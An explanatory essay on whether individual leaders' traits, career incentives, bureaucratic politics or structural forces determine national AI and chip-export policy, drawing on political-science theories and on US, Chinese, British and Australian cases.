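# How much individual leaders' traits determine national AI policy

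## What it means for a leader to determine AI policy

National AI policy is the set of decisions by which a government promotes, funds, restricts and uses artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Scholars disagree about how far such decisions depend on the government's leader. Kaarbo (2018) points out in *Personality and International Politics* that structural explanations, which explain a country's behaviour mainly by its circumstances, have dominated the study of international politics despite a long line of research on the psychology of decision-makers.

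A leader can change some parts of AI policy alone. On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Donald Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. But no president can rebuild the chip supply chain within a term. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC announced an advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020, during Trump's first term, and began volume production there only in late 2024, near the end of Biden's presidency.

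### Four kinds of cause

A *leader trait* is a lasting personal feature that someone brings into office, such as a belief, temperament, skill or formative experience. A *career incentive* is a reward or threat attached to the office or the next one (election, promotion, money, survival) that would influence most people who held the post. *Bureaucratic politics* is the bargaining among agencies and officials that produces a government's decisions and shapes how those decisions are carried out. A *structural force* is a pressure that acts on a country whoever governs it, such as rivalry with another state, market size or control of a supply chain.

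The same decision can often fit all four. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". He signed the order about a week after a speech at the United Nations (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Stanciuc found no consultation other than a poll of Trump's social media followers.

Trump's order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" could be explained by his habit of renaming things. He had already renamed the Gulf of Mexico and the Department of Defense, and he said he liked the new word. Career incentives could just as easily explain the order, which came five weeks before the midterm elections. Politico, quoted by Political Wire in *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described it as an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in. The White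 House gave a structural reason, saying that the systems had outgrown a name from the 1950s. Bureaucratic politics is evident in how agencies carried out the order. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found officials mostly compliant, yet the State Department was using both terms on a single web page, and half of the 12 science projects in an Energy Department announcement still had "AI" in their descriptions.

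Of these readings, the structural one is the weakest, because every government faces the same technology, yet California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Newsom is a Democrat and had his own reasons to defy Trump, so the comparison is far from perfect. The trait and the incentive are harder to distinguish. A president who likes renaming things and a president who wants voters to worry less about AI would sign the same order, and Trump may well have been both. Inferring motives from a decision rarely settles which explanation is right, so political scientists prefer to ask what would have happened otherwise.

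### Greenstein's two tests

The American political scientist Fred Greenstein put that question in its standard form in *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967), where he split the vague claim that "individuals matter" into two claims that can be true or false independently.

*Action dispensability* is about whether the outcome would have come about without the leader's act. If so, the act was dispensable. Greenstein thought a leader's acts were more likely to make a difference when circumstances were open to change, the leader held a strategic position, and the leader had the skill to use it. He added that skill can itself make circumstances more or less open, so an analyst who treats the situation as fixed will underrate the individual.

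To test for *actor dispensability*, the analyst imagines a different person in the same office and circumstances and considers whether that person would have acted differently. Greenstein added that the test shows whether the actor's personal characteristics are dispensable, not whether the actor is, since someone has to sign the order.

The usual illustration comes from the US presidential election of 2000, which George W. Bush narrowly won over Al Gore. An article from the University of Virginia's Batten School argues that any American president would probably have invaded Afghanistan in 2001, but that Gore would probably not have invaded Iraq in 2003. The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?* draws the same comparison. On this account, both invasions needed a presidential order, but only the invasion of Iraq also needed something particular to Bush. Such counterfactuals can't be proved,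 and the political scientist Frank Harvey has argued at book length that Gore would probably have gone to war in Iraq too.

A leader can also be unusual without changing policy. Mukunda's 2011 doctoral thesis, *The paths of glory*, compared several leaders with the people who might have held their posts. Mukunda found that where Neville Chamberlain and his potential replacements disagreed about appeasing Germany, British policy followed the replacements' preferences. Someone who knew only what Chamberlain's party would accept would have predicted the policy better than someone who understood his psychology perfectly.

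The renaming order passes both tests easily. Federal agencies would not have changed their vocabulary without it, and it is hard to name another plausible president who would have signed it. But the order changed very little, since it leaves the legal definition of the technology unchanged and exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. Passing Greenstein's tests shows that a person made a difference, but not how large the difference was.

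### The comparison is with a plausible replacement

To judge actor dispensability, Greenstein proposed imagining how "other available actors" would have performed in comparable circumstances. A *leader effect* is therefore the difference in an outcome caused by having one leader rather than another who could plausibly have held the office. The most common mistake in judging dispensability is a careless choice of comparison, such as comparing the leader with an empty office. Concluding that President X determined a policy because there would have been no order without X credits the person with everything the office does.

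In the language of probability,

leader effect = P(outcome with the actual leader) − average of P(outcome with each replacement),

where the average gives more weight to the replacements who were likelier to take office. Take some invented numbers. An analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that the sitting president will approve a certain chip sale. Two other people could have won the office. The likelier of them, with a weight of 0.6, would approve the sale with a probability of 70%; the other, with a weight of 0.4, would do so with a probability of 45%. The average for the replacements is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60%, so the leader effect is 20 percentage points. Against an empty office, where nobody can approve anything, it would look like 80.

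The answer then depends on which alternative leaders count as plausible. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, proposes working with things that did not happen but easily could have, and warns against "counterfactuals of convenience", which analysts build to support a conclusion they already favour. For a US president, at least two choices are reasonable. Comparing Trump with Kamala Harris, his opponent in 2024, mixes the effect of the person with the effect of the party, while comparing him with another Republican comes closer to isolating the effect of the person.

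The replacements may also be very similar to the winner. Parties and institutions screen candidates, which makes those who reach the top more alike. Mukunda calls this *leader filtration*. After strict filtration, the runner-up would have done much the same as the winner, so the leader effect is smaller even if the office is very powerful. Leaders who bypass the filter can differ greatly from the alternatives.

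Even a large leader effect does not prove that a trait caused it. A new president also brings different donors and advisers, and a different set of voters to please, so policy may change because of career incentives or bureaucratic politics rather than the president's temperament.

### Direction, timing, legal form and durability

"AI policy changed" can mean several things, and a leader may control one of them without controlling the rest.

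*Direction* is what a policy aims to bring about, such as more or fewer chip sales to China, or tighter or looser rules for developers. A *policy reversal* is a change of direction. For example, the Trump administration halted sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip designed to fit US export limits, in April 2025 and let them resume in July.

*Timing* is when the government acts. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces chip export controls, issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in third countries. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The scandal may explain why the rule came in November, but not the aim of keeping such chips from China, which goes back to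 Biden's controls of October 2022, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

*Legal form* is the instrument that carries the policy, and it can change long after the policy's direction does. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports worldwide. The Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule stayed on the books for well over a year, until the department formally repealed it in late 2026, as Gayed (2026) reported in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

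*Durability* is how long the policy lasts once the leader loses interest or leaves. The next president can cancel the renaming order as quickly as Trump signed it, and Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, has predicted that Congress will not adopt the term. But a short-lived policy can have lasting results. *The Strategist*'s article calls foreign policy path dependent, meaning that fairly small early choices can lead to large differences later. For example, a government that withdraws an export licence will have trouble getting back the chips that the buyer has already installed.

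### The instruments and who controls them

How much a leader can do alone depends heavily on the policy instrument. An *export control* is a rule requiring a government licence to send specified goods or technology to specified buyers or countries. A *licence decision* applies that rule to one sale. The table lists the main instruments, with the United Kingdom as the parliamentary example. Times start at the decision to act and exclude the months of drafting that often precede it.

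| Instrument | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | President alone; a day | No exact equivalent. The State Council (the cabinet) or ministries issue regulations, usually over months | No exact equivalent. Ministers use powers that Parliament has already given them; often days |
| Export rule | BIS, often on White House instructions; days | Ministry of Commerce; as little as a day | Business and trade secretary, by secondary legislation; days to weeks |
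| Licence decision | BIS with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and the president as final arbiter; up to 90 days for a standard case | Ministry of Commerce; up to 45 working days for goods with civil and military uses | Business and trade secretary, on other departments' advice; usually weeks |
| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto; months to years | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, normally after three readings; months to years | A government with a Commons majority; usually months, a day in an emergency |
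| Budget | President proposes, Congress decides; yearly | State Council drafts, National People's Congress approves; each March | Chancellor proposes, Commons majority approves; yearly |
| Party directive | No legal force | Communist Party leadership; one meeting to issue, months or years to carry out | Binds MPs through party discipline, with no legal force over departments |

American presidents are strongest at the top of this table. BIS filed its November 2026 rule on a Monday, and it took effect that Thursday, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But the agency that issues a rule may not have written it. BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, had directed and written the text, so an analyst who looked only at the Commerce Department's views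 would have missed the officials responsible.

American presidents have the least freedom when AI policy requires a statute. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft AI law that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September lawmakers were more willing to regulate, but McDaniel did not expect a quick path to legislation (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). After the November midterms, Smith still considered a federal standard only a possibility (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

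In China, party directives outrank the other instruments because the ministries and the legislature work under the party's leadership. A directive sets direction quickly but leaves most details to officials, who bargain over them as they write the rules. For example, China's internet regulator published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version, which took effect that August, was softer.

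A British prime minister cannot issue executive orders but has more control over the legislature than an American president does. In April 2025 Parliament passed an emergency law on the steel industry in a single day. Governments can also change spending plans quickly. Within about a month of its election in July 2024, the new Labour government had shelved £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, though it revived the project in June 2025. Much of a prime minister's personal influence is indirect. Kaarbo lists setting the agenda, choosing advisers and appointing cabinet ministers, who hold most of the legal powers in the table. A prime minister who loses the party's support can lose office between elections.

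## The view that leaders decide

A leader can hold wide powers and still use them much as any rival for the job would have. Byman and Pollack (2001), in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, think this happens less often than most political scientists assume. They begin with Russia in January 1762, when Empress Elizabeth died during a war that had brought Prussia close to collapse. Her heir, Peter III, idolised the Prussian king, Frederick the Great, and immediately made peace, although Russia's army, geography and rivals had not changed.

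### Why individuals are worth studying

The usual reasons for leaving individuals out of theories of international politics come largely from the American scholar Kenneth Waltz. He argued in 1959 that human nature is constant, so it cannot explain why countries are sometimes at war and sometimes at peace. Byman and Pollack reply that personalities vary a great deal. A few leaders are reckless or greedy, a few are generous and most are mixtures, and these differences might well explain why some countries fight more than others.

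Waltz also valued parsimony, the ability of a theory to explain a lot with few variables, and including every leader's character would add too many. Byman and Pollack write that a model with hundreds of variables that predicted perfectly would be far more useful than a simple one that captured only occasional tendencies. They are right, but no such model exists. With few comparable cases, it is easy to find traits that seem to explain past leaders' decisions but don't predict the next leader's.

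Another objection is that every state has to put its own security first, so its leader's aims hardly matter. Byman and Pollack answer that some states risk their security for territory or prestige, and that leaders often set those aims. They compare Iraq and Syria at the end of the Cold War. Saddam Hussein and Hafez al-Assad were both brutal dictators, and both concluded that losing their Soviet protector would expose them to more pressure from the United States and Israel. Saddam invaded Kuwait, while Assad joined the American-led coalition against Iraq and curbed Syria's involvement in international terrorism. The comparison is imperfect because Iraq had heavy debts from its war with Iran, but no one could have predicted from the need for security alone which of the two would attack.

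Byman and Pollack do not expect leaders to matter equally at all times. Three of their 13 hypotheses concern the conditions under which a leader's personality should count most:

- Power is concentrated in the leader's hands, usually because other institutions are weak or unformed.
- Pressures from abroad, from domestic politics and from the bureaucracy conflict or are ambiguous.
- Circumstances are changing quickly, so that one person can act while parliaments and large ministries are still deliberating.

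Byman and Pollack's example of conflicting pressures is the Falklands War of 1982. After Argentina seized the islands, the Foreign Office advised Margaret Thatcher against sending a task force, defence officials doubted that Britain could retake them, and the Treasury worried about the cost. Thatcher went to war anyway. Many analysts have since attributed her decision to her government's unpopularity, but Byman and Pollack point out that in slightly more than half of the opinion polls taken before the fighting, the public thought the islands were not worth British casualties. The polls don't fully rule out a career motive, because a prime minister who accepted the loss of the islands might also have lost office.

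Byman and Pollack say they chose "easy" cases, where the individual's influence was obvious, because they wanted to produce hypotheses for others to test. Their conditions are therefore educated guesses, based largely on leaders like Napoleon and Hitler. They also don't explain how a trait turns into a policy, which other scholars have tried to do.

### Beliefs formed before office

Saunders (2009), in *Transformative Choices*, asked why American presidents intervened in the same foreign conflict in different ways. She argued that leaders take office with a belief about where threats come from, and that this belief affects what they try to do.

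*Internally focused* leaders think a country's dangerous behaviour comes from its domestic institutions. *Externally focused* leaders judge a country by its foreign policy and alliances, and think any government might behave badly, whatever its institutions. All American presidents in the Cold War opposed communism, but the two types disagreed about what made communist countries dangerous.

The belief affects policy in two ways. It changes what the leader counts as success. An internally focused president will commit more to reforming another country's institutions, while an externally focused one will settle for a friendly dictator. The belief also changes what the leader prepares for, because presidents choose staff, set budgets, create offices and order contingency plans well before any crisis. When a crisis comes, these preparations make one option look easier or more likely to work than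 another.

Saunders tested the argument on John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson in Vietnam. She established their beliefs from archives and other historical sources on the years before each became president. This avoids the circularity of inferring a belief from the decision it is supposed to explain. Kennedy, the more internally focused of the two, chose a strategy of deep interference in South Vietnam's affairs, while Johnson concentrated on defeating aggression from North Vietnam. The comparison holds a lot constant because both were Democrats facing the same superpower rival, and Johnson kept most of Kennedy's senior foreign policy advisers.

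The comparison between Kennedy and Johnson can't hold the war constant. By 1965 South Vietnam's government was weaker than in 1961 and regular North Vietnamese units were entering the South, so Kennedy might have moved towards Johnson's strategy had he lived. Saunders says that her theory explains more about a leader's initial choice than about later changes, which battlefield or political realities may force. Presidents also don't always get the capabilities they ask for. Many historians think that the US Army resisted Kennedy's attempt to build up its ability to fight guerrillas.

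Rachel Whitlark found a similar contrast between the same two presidents over China's nuclear programme. According to a review by the Carnegie Endowment (2018), Kennedy was pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons and considered a range of military options against China. Johnson was more optimistic, and those options were no longer under consideration by the eve of China's first test. The test took place in October 1964, less than three weeks before Johnson stood for election, and that timing would have made almost any president reluctant to start a war. Even so, the two studies, which examine different problems, both suggest that a president's earlier beliefs affect which options are seriously considered.

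### Leaders who challenge constraints

A strong belief matters less if the leader who holds it gives way at the first sign of opposition. *Who Leads Matters* (Hermann, Preston and colleagues, 2001) therefore sorts leaders into four styles, based on whether they challenge or respect political constraints and whether they are open to information or look mainly for support for their existing views.

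| Style | Constraints | Information | Their example | Best guide to the leader's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crusader | Challenges | Mostly closed | Fidel Castro, Cuba | The leader's own beliefs |
| Strategist | Challenges | Open | Hafez al-Assad, Syria | The leader's goals, and whether the moment suits them |
| Pragmatist | Respects | Mostly closed | Mohammad Khatami, Iran | The leader's goals, within the limits of the office |
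| Opportunist | Respects | Open | Zoran Djindjic, Serbia | What important supporters will accept |

A third question is whether the leader cares more about solving a problem or about relationships with other people. The answer divides each style into two, making eight styles.

Knowing a leader's beliefs is therefore more useful for predicting policy under some leaders than under others. An analyst who understood Castro's convictions could predict a good deal of Cuban policy, but an analyst studying an opportunist would do better to study the coalition around the leader. Hermann and colleagues cite research that found both types in the Soviet Politburo: advocates, who spent their time building a case and lobbying for it, and cue-takers, who found out where others stood before choosing a position.

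Political systems also attract or select different types of leader. Among 110 heads of state in office between 1959 and 1987, those who were less sensitive to their political surroundings tended to govern autocracies. The association was moderately strong, with a gamma of 0.56 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Some of what looks like a dictator's personality may therefore result from how dictatorships choose their rulers.

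Even a leader with the right temperament and enough power has to take an interest in an issue to shape policy on it. Hermann and colleagues find that powerful leaders tend to take charge personally when they care about foreign policy in general or the issue in particular, when the government sees a crisis, or during summits and other high-level diplomacy. Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain, could have decided any question of foreign policy, but he reportedly left most of them to his foreign and economics ministers and stepped in when something affected the survival of his regime, such as the agreements on American military bases.

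### How leaders reach the top

None of this shows how often unusual leaders come to power. Mukunda explains that with his theory of leader filtration, in which unusual leaders are mostly those who bypassed the normal screening of candidates. In the theory's second stage, the constraints new leaders face in office determine whether their unusual traits affect policy.

A small model, which is not Mukunda's own, shows how the stages combine. Place each possible leader's preferred policy on a scale, and let σ be the standard deviation, or spread, of those preferences among the people who could plausibly win. If the winner and the runner-up are independent draws from a bell curve, their preferences will differ by about 1.13σ on average. Suppose that a leader can move policy only a fraction *k* of the way from where it stands to where he or she wants it. Then

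average difference in policy ≈ 1.13 × *k* × σ.

An outsider in a weak office can matter less than an insider in a strong one. With a strictly screened pool (σ = 10) and an office that lets its holder go half the way (*k* = 0.5), the difference is 5.6 points. With loose screening (σ = 30), it is 17 points in the same office but 3.4 points in one that lets its holder go only a tenth of the way (*k* = 0.1).

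The theory predicts that the performance of lightly filtered leaders will vary more. Mukunda tested this with historians' rankings of American presidents and found strong support, with unfiltered presidents overrepresented at both the top and the bottom. He also compared leaders' decisions with what their likely rivals would have done. Thomas Jefferson, a filtered president, handled the Louisiana Purchase of 1803 much as his rivals would have, while Abraham Lincoln and Woodrow Wilson, both unfiltered, made radically different choices from those their rivals would have made. The British example is Winston Churchill, who did not want to explore peace terms in May 1940, although his likeliest rival, Lord Halifax, did.

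The rankings are an unreliable measure of influence. Historians tend to remember presidents who governed in dramatic times, and dramatic times may also help outsiders win. Lincoln was elected in 1860, when slavery had split the parties that would normally have screened him out. A crisis can both bring an unusual leader to power and lead to large consequences, which makes the leader look like the whole cause.

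Filtration also gives little indication of what an unusual leader will do. Before the 2012 US presidential election, the Harvard Gazette (2012) noted that Barack Obama and Mitt Romney had both spent few years in politics, so both were potentially high-impact under Mukunda's theory, which favoured neither. In Fortune's *Does experience really count for leaders* (2012), the reviewer of Mukunda's book found the theory intriguing but saw no clear answer on how to evaluate candidates. The theory gives forecasters a reason to widen their range of outcomes, but doesn't help them decide which way to shift their central estimate.

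### Why some leaders wanted nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a good test of whether leaders matter, because many countries could have built them but few did. In the 1960s, the American government and others predicted that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the end of the 1970s. Three decades later, Hymans counted fewer than ten in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006). He thinks that most leaders never wanted the bomb, and that those who did shared a particular idea of their nation.

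Hymans calls these leaders *oppositional nationalists*. They see their country as naturally at odds with an outside enemy, which produces fear, and as that enemy's equal or superior, which produces pride. Leaders who feel fear without pride seek protection from a stronger ally, while those who feel pride without fear may build reactors or campaign for disarmament. In his account, only leaders who feel both regard the bomb as a necessity.

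*Isotopes and Identity* (Hymans 2000) traces this through a series of Australian prime ministers. Robert Menzies, who governed from 1949 to 1966, feared Asian communism but did not believe that Australia could defend itself alone. In 1950, without consulting his cabinet, he agreed to let Britain test nuclear weapons on Australian territory, hoping to tie Britain to Australia's defence. In June 1961, a week after his military chiefs warned that China might explode a nuclear device by the end of the year, he sought a British commitment to supply a nuclear capability if Australia ever needed one. When the Chinese threat seemed less urgent, Menzies stopped asking, and he never tried to build an Australian bomb.

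John Gorton had the same fear of communist Asia but much more confidence in Australia. As a senator in 1957, he argued that the country should not rely solely on British and American bombs. He became prime minister early in 1968, after Harold Holt drowned, and officials soon estimated the cost of a weapons programme. One version would have cost 144 million Australian dollars and, within seven to ten years, yielded enough plutonium for 30 bombs a year. Gorton also resisted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In his 1969 election campaign, he proposed a nuclear power station at Jervis Bay, on the coast of New South Wales. He admitted 30 years later that he had wanted it partly because it could make material for a bomb.

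Gorton got neither the bomb nor the power station. Most of the government opposed an Australian weapon, so he and his main ally, the atomic energy chief Philip Baxter, had to defend the reactor on economic grounds. Baxter wanted a Canadian design well suited to making plutonium, but his own commission's scientists preferred a British one for technical and safety reasons, and he gave way. Gorton signed the treaty in February 1970 without ratifying it and lost office in March 1971. His successor, William McMahon, quickly shelved the reactor. Gough Whitlam's Labor government cancelled it and ratified the treaty in January 1973.

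The change from Gorton to McMahon comes close to an ideal test of a leader effect. Both men belonged to the same party, and while serving in Gorton's cabinet, McMahon had privately asked the Americans to press Gorton into signing the treaty. When McMahon replaced him, the government's aims changed while Australia's geography and enemies stayed the same. Whitlam is a less useful comparison because his arrival also changed the governing party.

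The main objection is that a leader can want a bomb and fail to get one. Hymans writes that oppositional nationalists "can be expected to turn that desire into state policy", but Gorton failed to do so in three years because he faced a hostile cabinet and officials who judged the reactors on their merits. His traits explain very well why he wanted a bomb, but they hardly explain the outcome. Menzies is also a difficult case for this view, because his policy changed with estimates of Chinese strength while his personality presumably stayed the same.

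The political scientist Jim Walsh gave more weight to officials, and thought that pressure from within the bureaucracy had pushed Menzies into the 1961 request. Hymans replies that steadily growing pressure would not explain why Australia then dropped the subject, or why it asked for nothing in return for joining a test ban treaty in 1963. He adds that the atomic energy commission had no single interest in a bomb, since its chief wanted one but his colleagues undermined the case for it.

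Australia also can't count as independent support for the theory, because Hymans revised the theory to fit it. Hymans (2021), in *Identity, Emotions, and Nuclear Proliferation*, recalls that he first thought fear and hatred of an enemy led leaders to seek a bomb. In Australia he found that every prime minister from Menzies to McMahon had plenty of both, but only Gorton pushed hard for a bomb. He added pride to the theory on the flight out of Sydney, which set Gorton apart as the only oppositional nationalist. Argentina, which he studied afterwards, is better evidence. Hymans expected to confirm that its military rulers had sought a bomb, but documents from the period convinced him that they had not.

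Larger samples offer some support for the general idea, though not for fear and pride in particular. In *Is the Pursuit of Nukes Driven by Leaders or Systems?*, Park (2023) studied 1,400 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000 and concluded that personality and experience influence whether they pursue nuclear weapons. Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis have made a similar case about leaders' backgrounds and war.

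### Do the conditions hold for AI?

Byman and Pollack wrote about war and alliances, so applying their conditions to AI is an extrapolation. The conditions fit the United States fairly well. Its AI institutions are young and easy to change. The Commerce Department launched an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and by June 2025 a new administration had renamed it and given it a different mission. Power over exports is concentrated, and a new export rule can take effect within days. The pressures also conflict, because selling advanced chips abroad earns money for American companies but may strengthen a rival's army. A president can therefore find respectable support for selling or for refusing. The conditions fit much less well when a policy needs a statute or new money, because Congress is an old institution that the president does not control.

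Donald Trump also looks like a clear case of light filtration, since he had held no public office or military post before he became president in 2017. The description fit less well by 2024, because he had served a full term, his party knew what it was choosing, and many of the Republicans who might have replaced him had adopted his positions. Light filtration the first time can make the later alternatives more alike, which would reduce the leader effect even if the leader remained just as unusual.

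Hymans argues that choosing nuclear weapons is a revolutionary decision with unknowable consequences, and that leaders facing it can do little except look inside themselves for guidance. Decisions about AI seem similarly new and unpredictable. If nobody can calculate their consequences, leaders' temperament and convictions have more influence.

But Gorton's fear of an Asian enemy went back to the Second World War, and he had been arguing about nuclear weapons for a decade before he took office. Saunders's mechanism also depends on beliefs that leaders form before taking office. Biden and Trump built their careers long before a president needed an opinion on advanced AI models. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in 2023 that Biden had found plenty more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain. In a July 2025 speech, Trump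 recalled that he had wanted to break up Nvidia before he knew much about it, and had dropped the idea when he heard how hard it would be for anyone to catch up with the company. These are only small anecdotes, but they suggest that both leaders were still forming their views.

A leader without a view on AI has to get one from somebody else, and may behave like the cue-takers in the Politburo. *How leaders perceive security dangers* lists personal interest and relevant expertise among the conditions under which leaders matter, but few heads of government know much about AI. According to the Drucker Institute's *A Great Leader, Filtered Or Unfiltered*, Mukunda's high-impact presidents tended to defy their experts and advisers, which takes some confidence about the subject.

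The novelty of AI probably strengthens a leader's influence on questions that resemble old ones and weakens it on others. Trump had complained publicly since 1987 that other countries were taking advantage of the United States in trade and defence, so he could have instincts about who should profit from selling chips without a theory of AI. It is much less obvious which old conviction a president could use to decide how to test an AI model for dangerous abilities before its release. Leaders' personal beliefs are therefore likely to affect export and trade decisions more than technical safety rules.

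Leaders who depend on advisers still have some influence over policy, because they choose those advisers. Hermann and colleagues find that goal-driven leaders pick associates who share their goals, while more responsive leaders recruit people with links to the groups whose support they need. If a leader's own beliefs drive AI policy, it should match what the leader said before taking office and survive the departure of particular aides, whereas policy based on the aides' beliefs should change when new aides replace them under the same leader.

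## The view that international competition and technology decide

Policy sometimes keeps the same direction even when a new leader and new aides arrive together, as structural theories predict. In January 2021 Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump and appointed his own senior officials, but he kept Trump's restrictions on Chinese technology companies and later went much further.

### Waltz's argument

Kenneth Waltz set out the best-known theory of this kind in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). There is no government above countries, which political scientists call *anarchy*, so each country, strong or weak, has to look after its own security. A country that falls behind may be dominated by a rival, so countries copy whatever makes their competitors strong and ally against any state that becomes too powerful. Leaders can ignore these pressures, but their countries then tend to lose influence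 or wars, which gives their successors a reason to change course. Waltz therefore thought he could explain the main patterns of world politics by counting the great powers and comparing their strength, without knowing anything about their leaders.

In Gavin's roundtable *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo compare the countries in this theory to billiard balls, because nothing inside them affects how they move. Waltz did not think his theory could explain particular foreign policy decisions, and he later wrote that structures "shape and shove" governments without determining what they do. This makes the theory hard to refute. A forecaster can't tell from competition with China alone, for example, whether a president will ban chip sales or allow them. The theory is more useful for predicting broad patterns. It implies that countries with very different leaders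 should adopt similar AI policies, that a country should mostly keep its policy when its leader changes, and that reversals should follow changes in circumstances.

A new technology can push governments to act, just as a rival country can. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within about a year China had regulated generative AI, Biden had signed his executive order on AI, Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety, and the European Union had agreed on its AI Act, with new provisions for general-purpose models. Xi Jinping, Biden and Rishi Sunak have little in common, so the new technology explains the timing much better than their personal traits do. It explains less about the content of the policies. China required chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", while Biden's order required developers to report their safety tests to the government.

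Structure also determines which leaders have a choice. American companies dominate chip-design software and supply much of the equipment for making chips, so any American president can restrict another country's access to advanced chips, while a Brazilian president who wanted to do the same could not.

Structural explanations should work best when the danger is obvious. The political science site Good Authority, using a phrase from the American political scientist Robert Jervis, notes that when the "room is on fire", everyone runs, whatever their personality. Leaders are also interchangeable in routine business, but between these extremes they often have several reasonable options. Even a serious threat may not be obvious to everyone. Casler and Yarhi-Milo recall that Winston Churchill warned of German aggression soon after Hitler took power, while Neville Chamberlain did not reach a similar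 view until March 1939. The risks from AI are at least as open to interpretation.

### Jervis's doubts about the evidence

Jervis, who had spent decades studying how leaders misread the world, was sceptical about their influence and addressed the question in an article, *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* (2013). According to Casler and Yarhi-Milo, he reviewed the American presidents since the Cold War and could not clearly infer that their differences explained much about the course of American foreign policy.

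One reason to doubt that leaders' traits determine policy is that presidents often end up closer to their predecessors than their campaigns suggested. In *President Trump and IR Theory*, Jervis (2017) cites Dwight Eisenhower, who campaigned on rolling communism back but kept the existing policy of containing it. Jervis also thought that George W. Bush's foreign policy changed more during his own presidency than it did when Barack Obama took over. If so, Bush's lasting traits cannot have been the main cause of the change during his presidency, since he had them throughout.

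A more serious problem is that circumstances help choose the leader, as Lincoln's rise also illustrates. Jervis wrote that when policy changes sharply after an election, the cause may be the coalition that put the new president in power. A researcher can then find a strong link between leaders and policies even if the leaders make no difference.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that half of all elections take place when relations with a rival are tense, and half when they are calm. In tense times, voters choose a hawk 80% of the time, and the government imposes technology controls 90% of the time, whoever wins. In calm times, voters choose a hawk 20% of the time, and the government imposes controls 10% of the time, again whoever wins. Then

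- share of hawks who impose controls = 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%
- share of doves who impose controls = 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

The gap is 48 percentage points, but the leader effect is zero, because the chance of controls in each of these elections would have been the same if the loser had won.

Jervis saw Trump's first election as close to an experiment, because Trump's views were very unusual while America's position in the world stayed much the same. To deal with the selection problem, he separated the policies that had helped Trump win from those that had not. Public discontent could explain both Trump's victory and his policies on trade and immigration. But Trump's wish for better relations with Russia had probably cost him votes, so a real change in Russia policy would have been his own doing.

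Four years later, in *The Trump Experiment Revisited*, Jervis (2021) described the results as a "muddy picture". Trump imposed tariffs and restricted immigration against the wishes of powerful business groups, which Jervis thought most standard theories would not have predicted. Trump made no progress with Russia, partly because Congress passed sanctions by veto-proof majorities and Vladimir Putin showed little interest in compromise. He opened negotiations with North Korea by holding a summit, which Jervis believed no earlier president would have done, but the talks achieved little because North Korea had its own aims and the power to pursue them.

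The North Korean case suggests that leaders have more control over their own government's policy than over its results. Similarly, a US president can decide whether American companies may sell chips to China, but not whether Chinese companies learn to make their own.

### What 74 national strategies have in common

The widest comparison of countries' AI plans is Faveri and Bhasin's *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026). They checked 205 UN member and non-member states and found that 95 had published a national AI strategy by the end of 2025. They counted only documents that dealt solely with AI and covered the whole country, which ruled out general digital strategies and plans for a single sector. They also excluded strategies that were not in English or not publicly available, but counted updated versions as separate strategies, which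 left 74 strategies.

Faveri and Bhasin read the strategies for recurring goals, approaches and principles, then reread each strategy and marked every item as present or absent. The table shows some of their counts.

| Element | Type | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | Principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 |
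| Becoming a leader in AI | Goal | 59 |
| Human dignity | Principle | Fewer than 35 |
| Public consultation | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 |
| National security | Goal | 15 |

The agreement on research and capacity fits the structural view well. Bangladesh and Israel, for example, both describe automation as a way to improve public services and free workers for more valuable tasks. So many different leaders are unlikely to have arrived at the same priorities through personal conviction. Although few of these governments can expect to lead in AI, most want to be among the leaders, which suggests that they see themselves as competing.

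But governments may also write similar strategies because they copy one another. The African strategies closely matched the African Union's, and Faveri and Bhasin suggest that countries with few AI policy experts may have used it as a template. They did not test what caused the similarities. Their claim that strategies are becoming more alike over time is less well supported than the totals, because they had only three strategies from 2017, 18 from 2019, and mostly between five and 12 from each other year.

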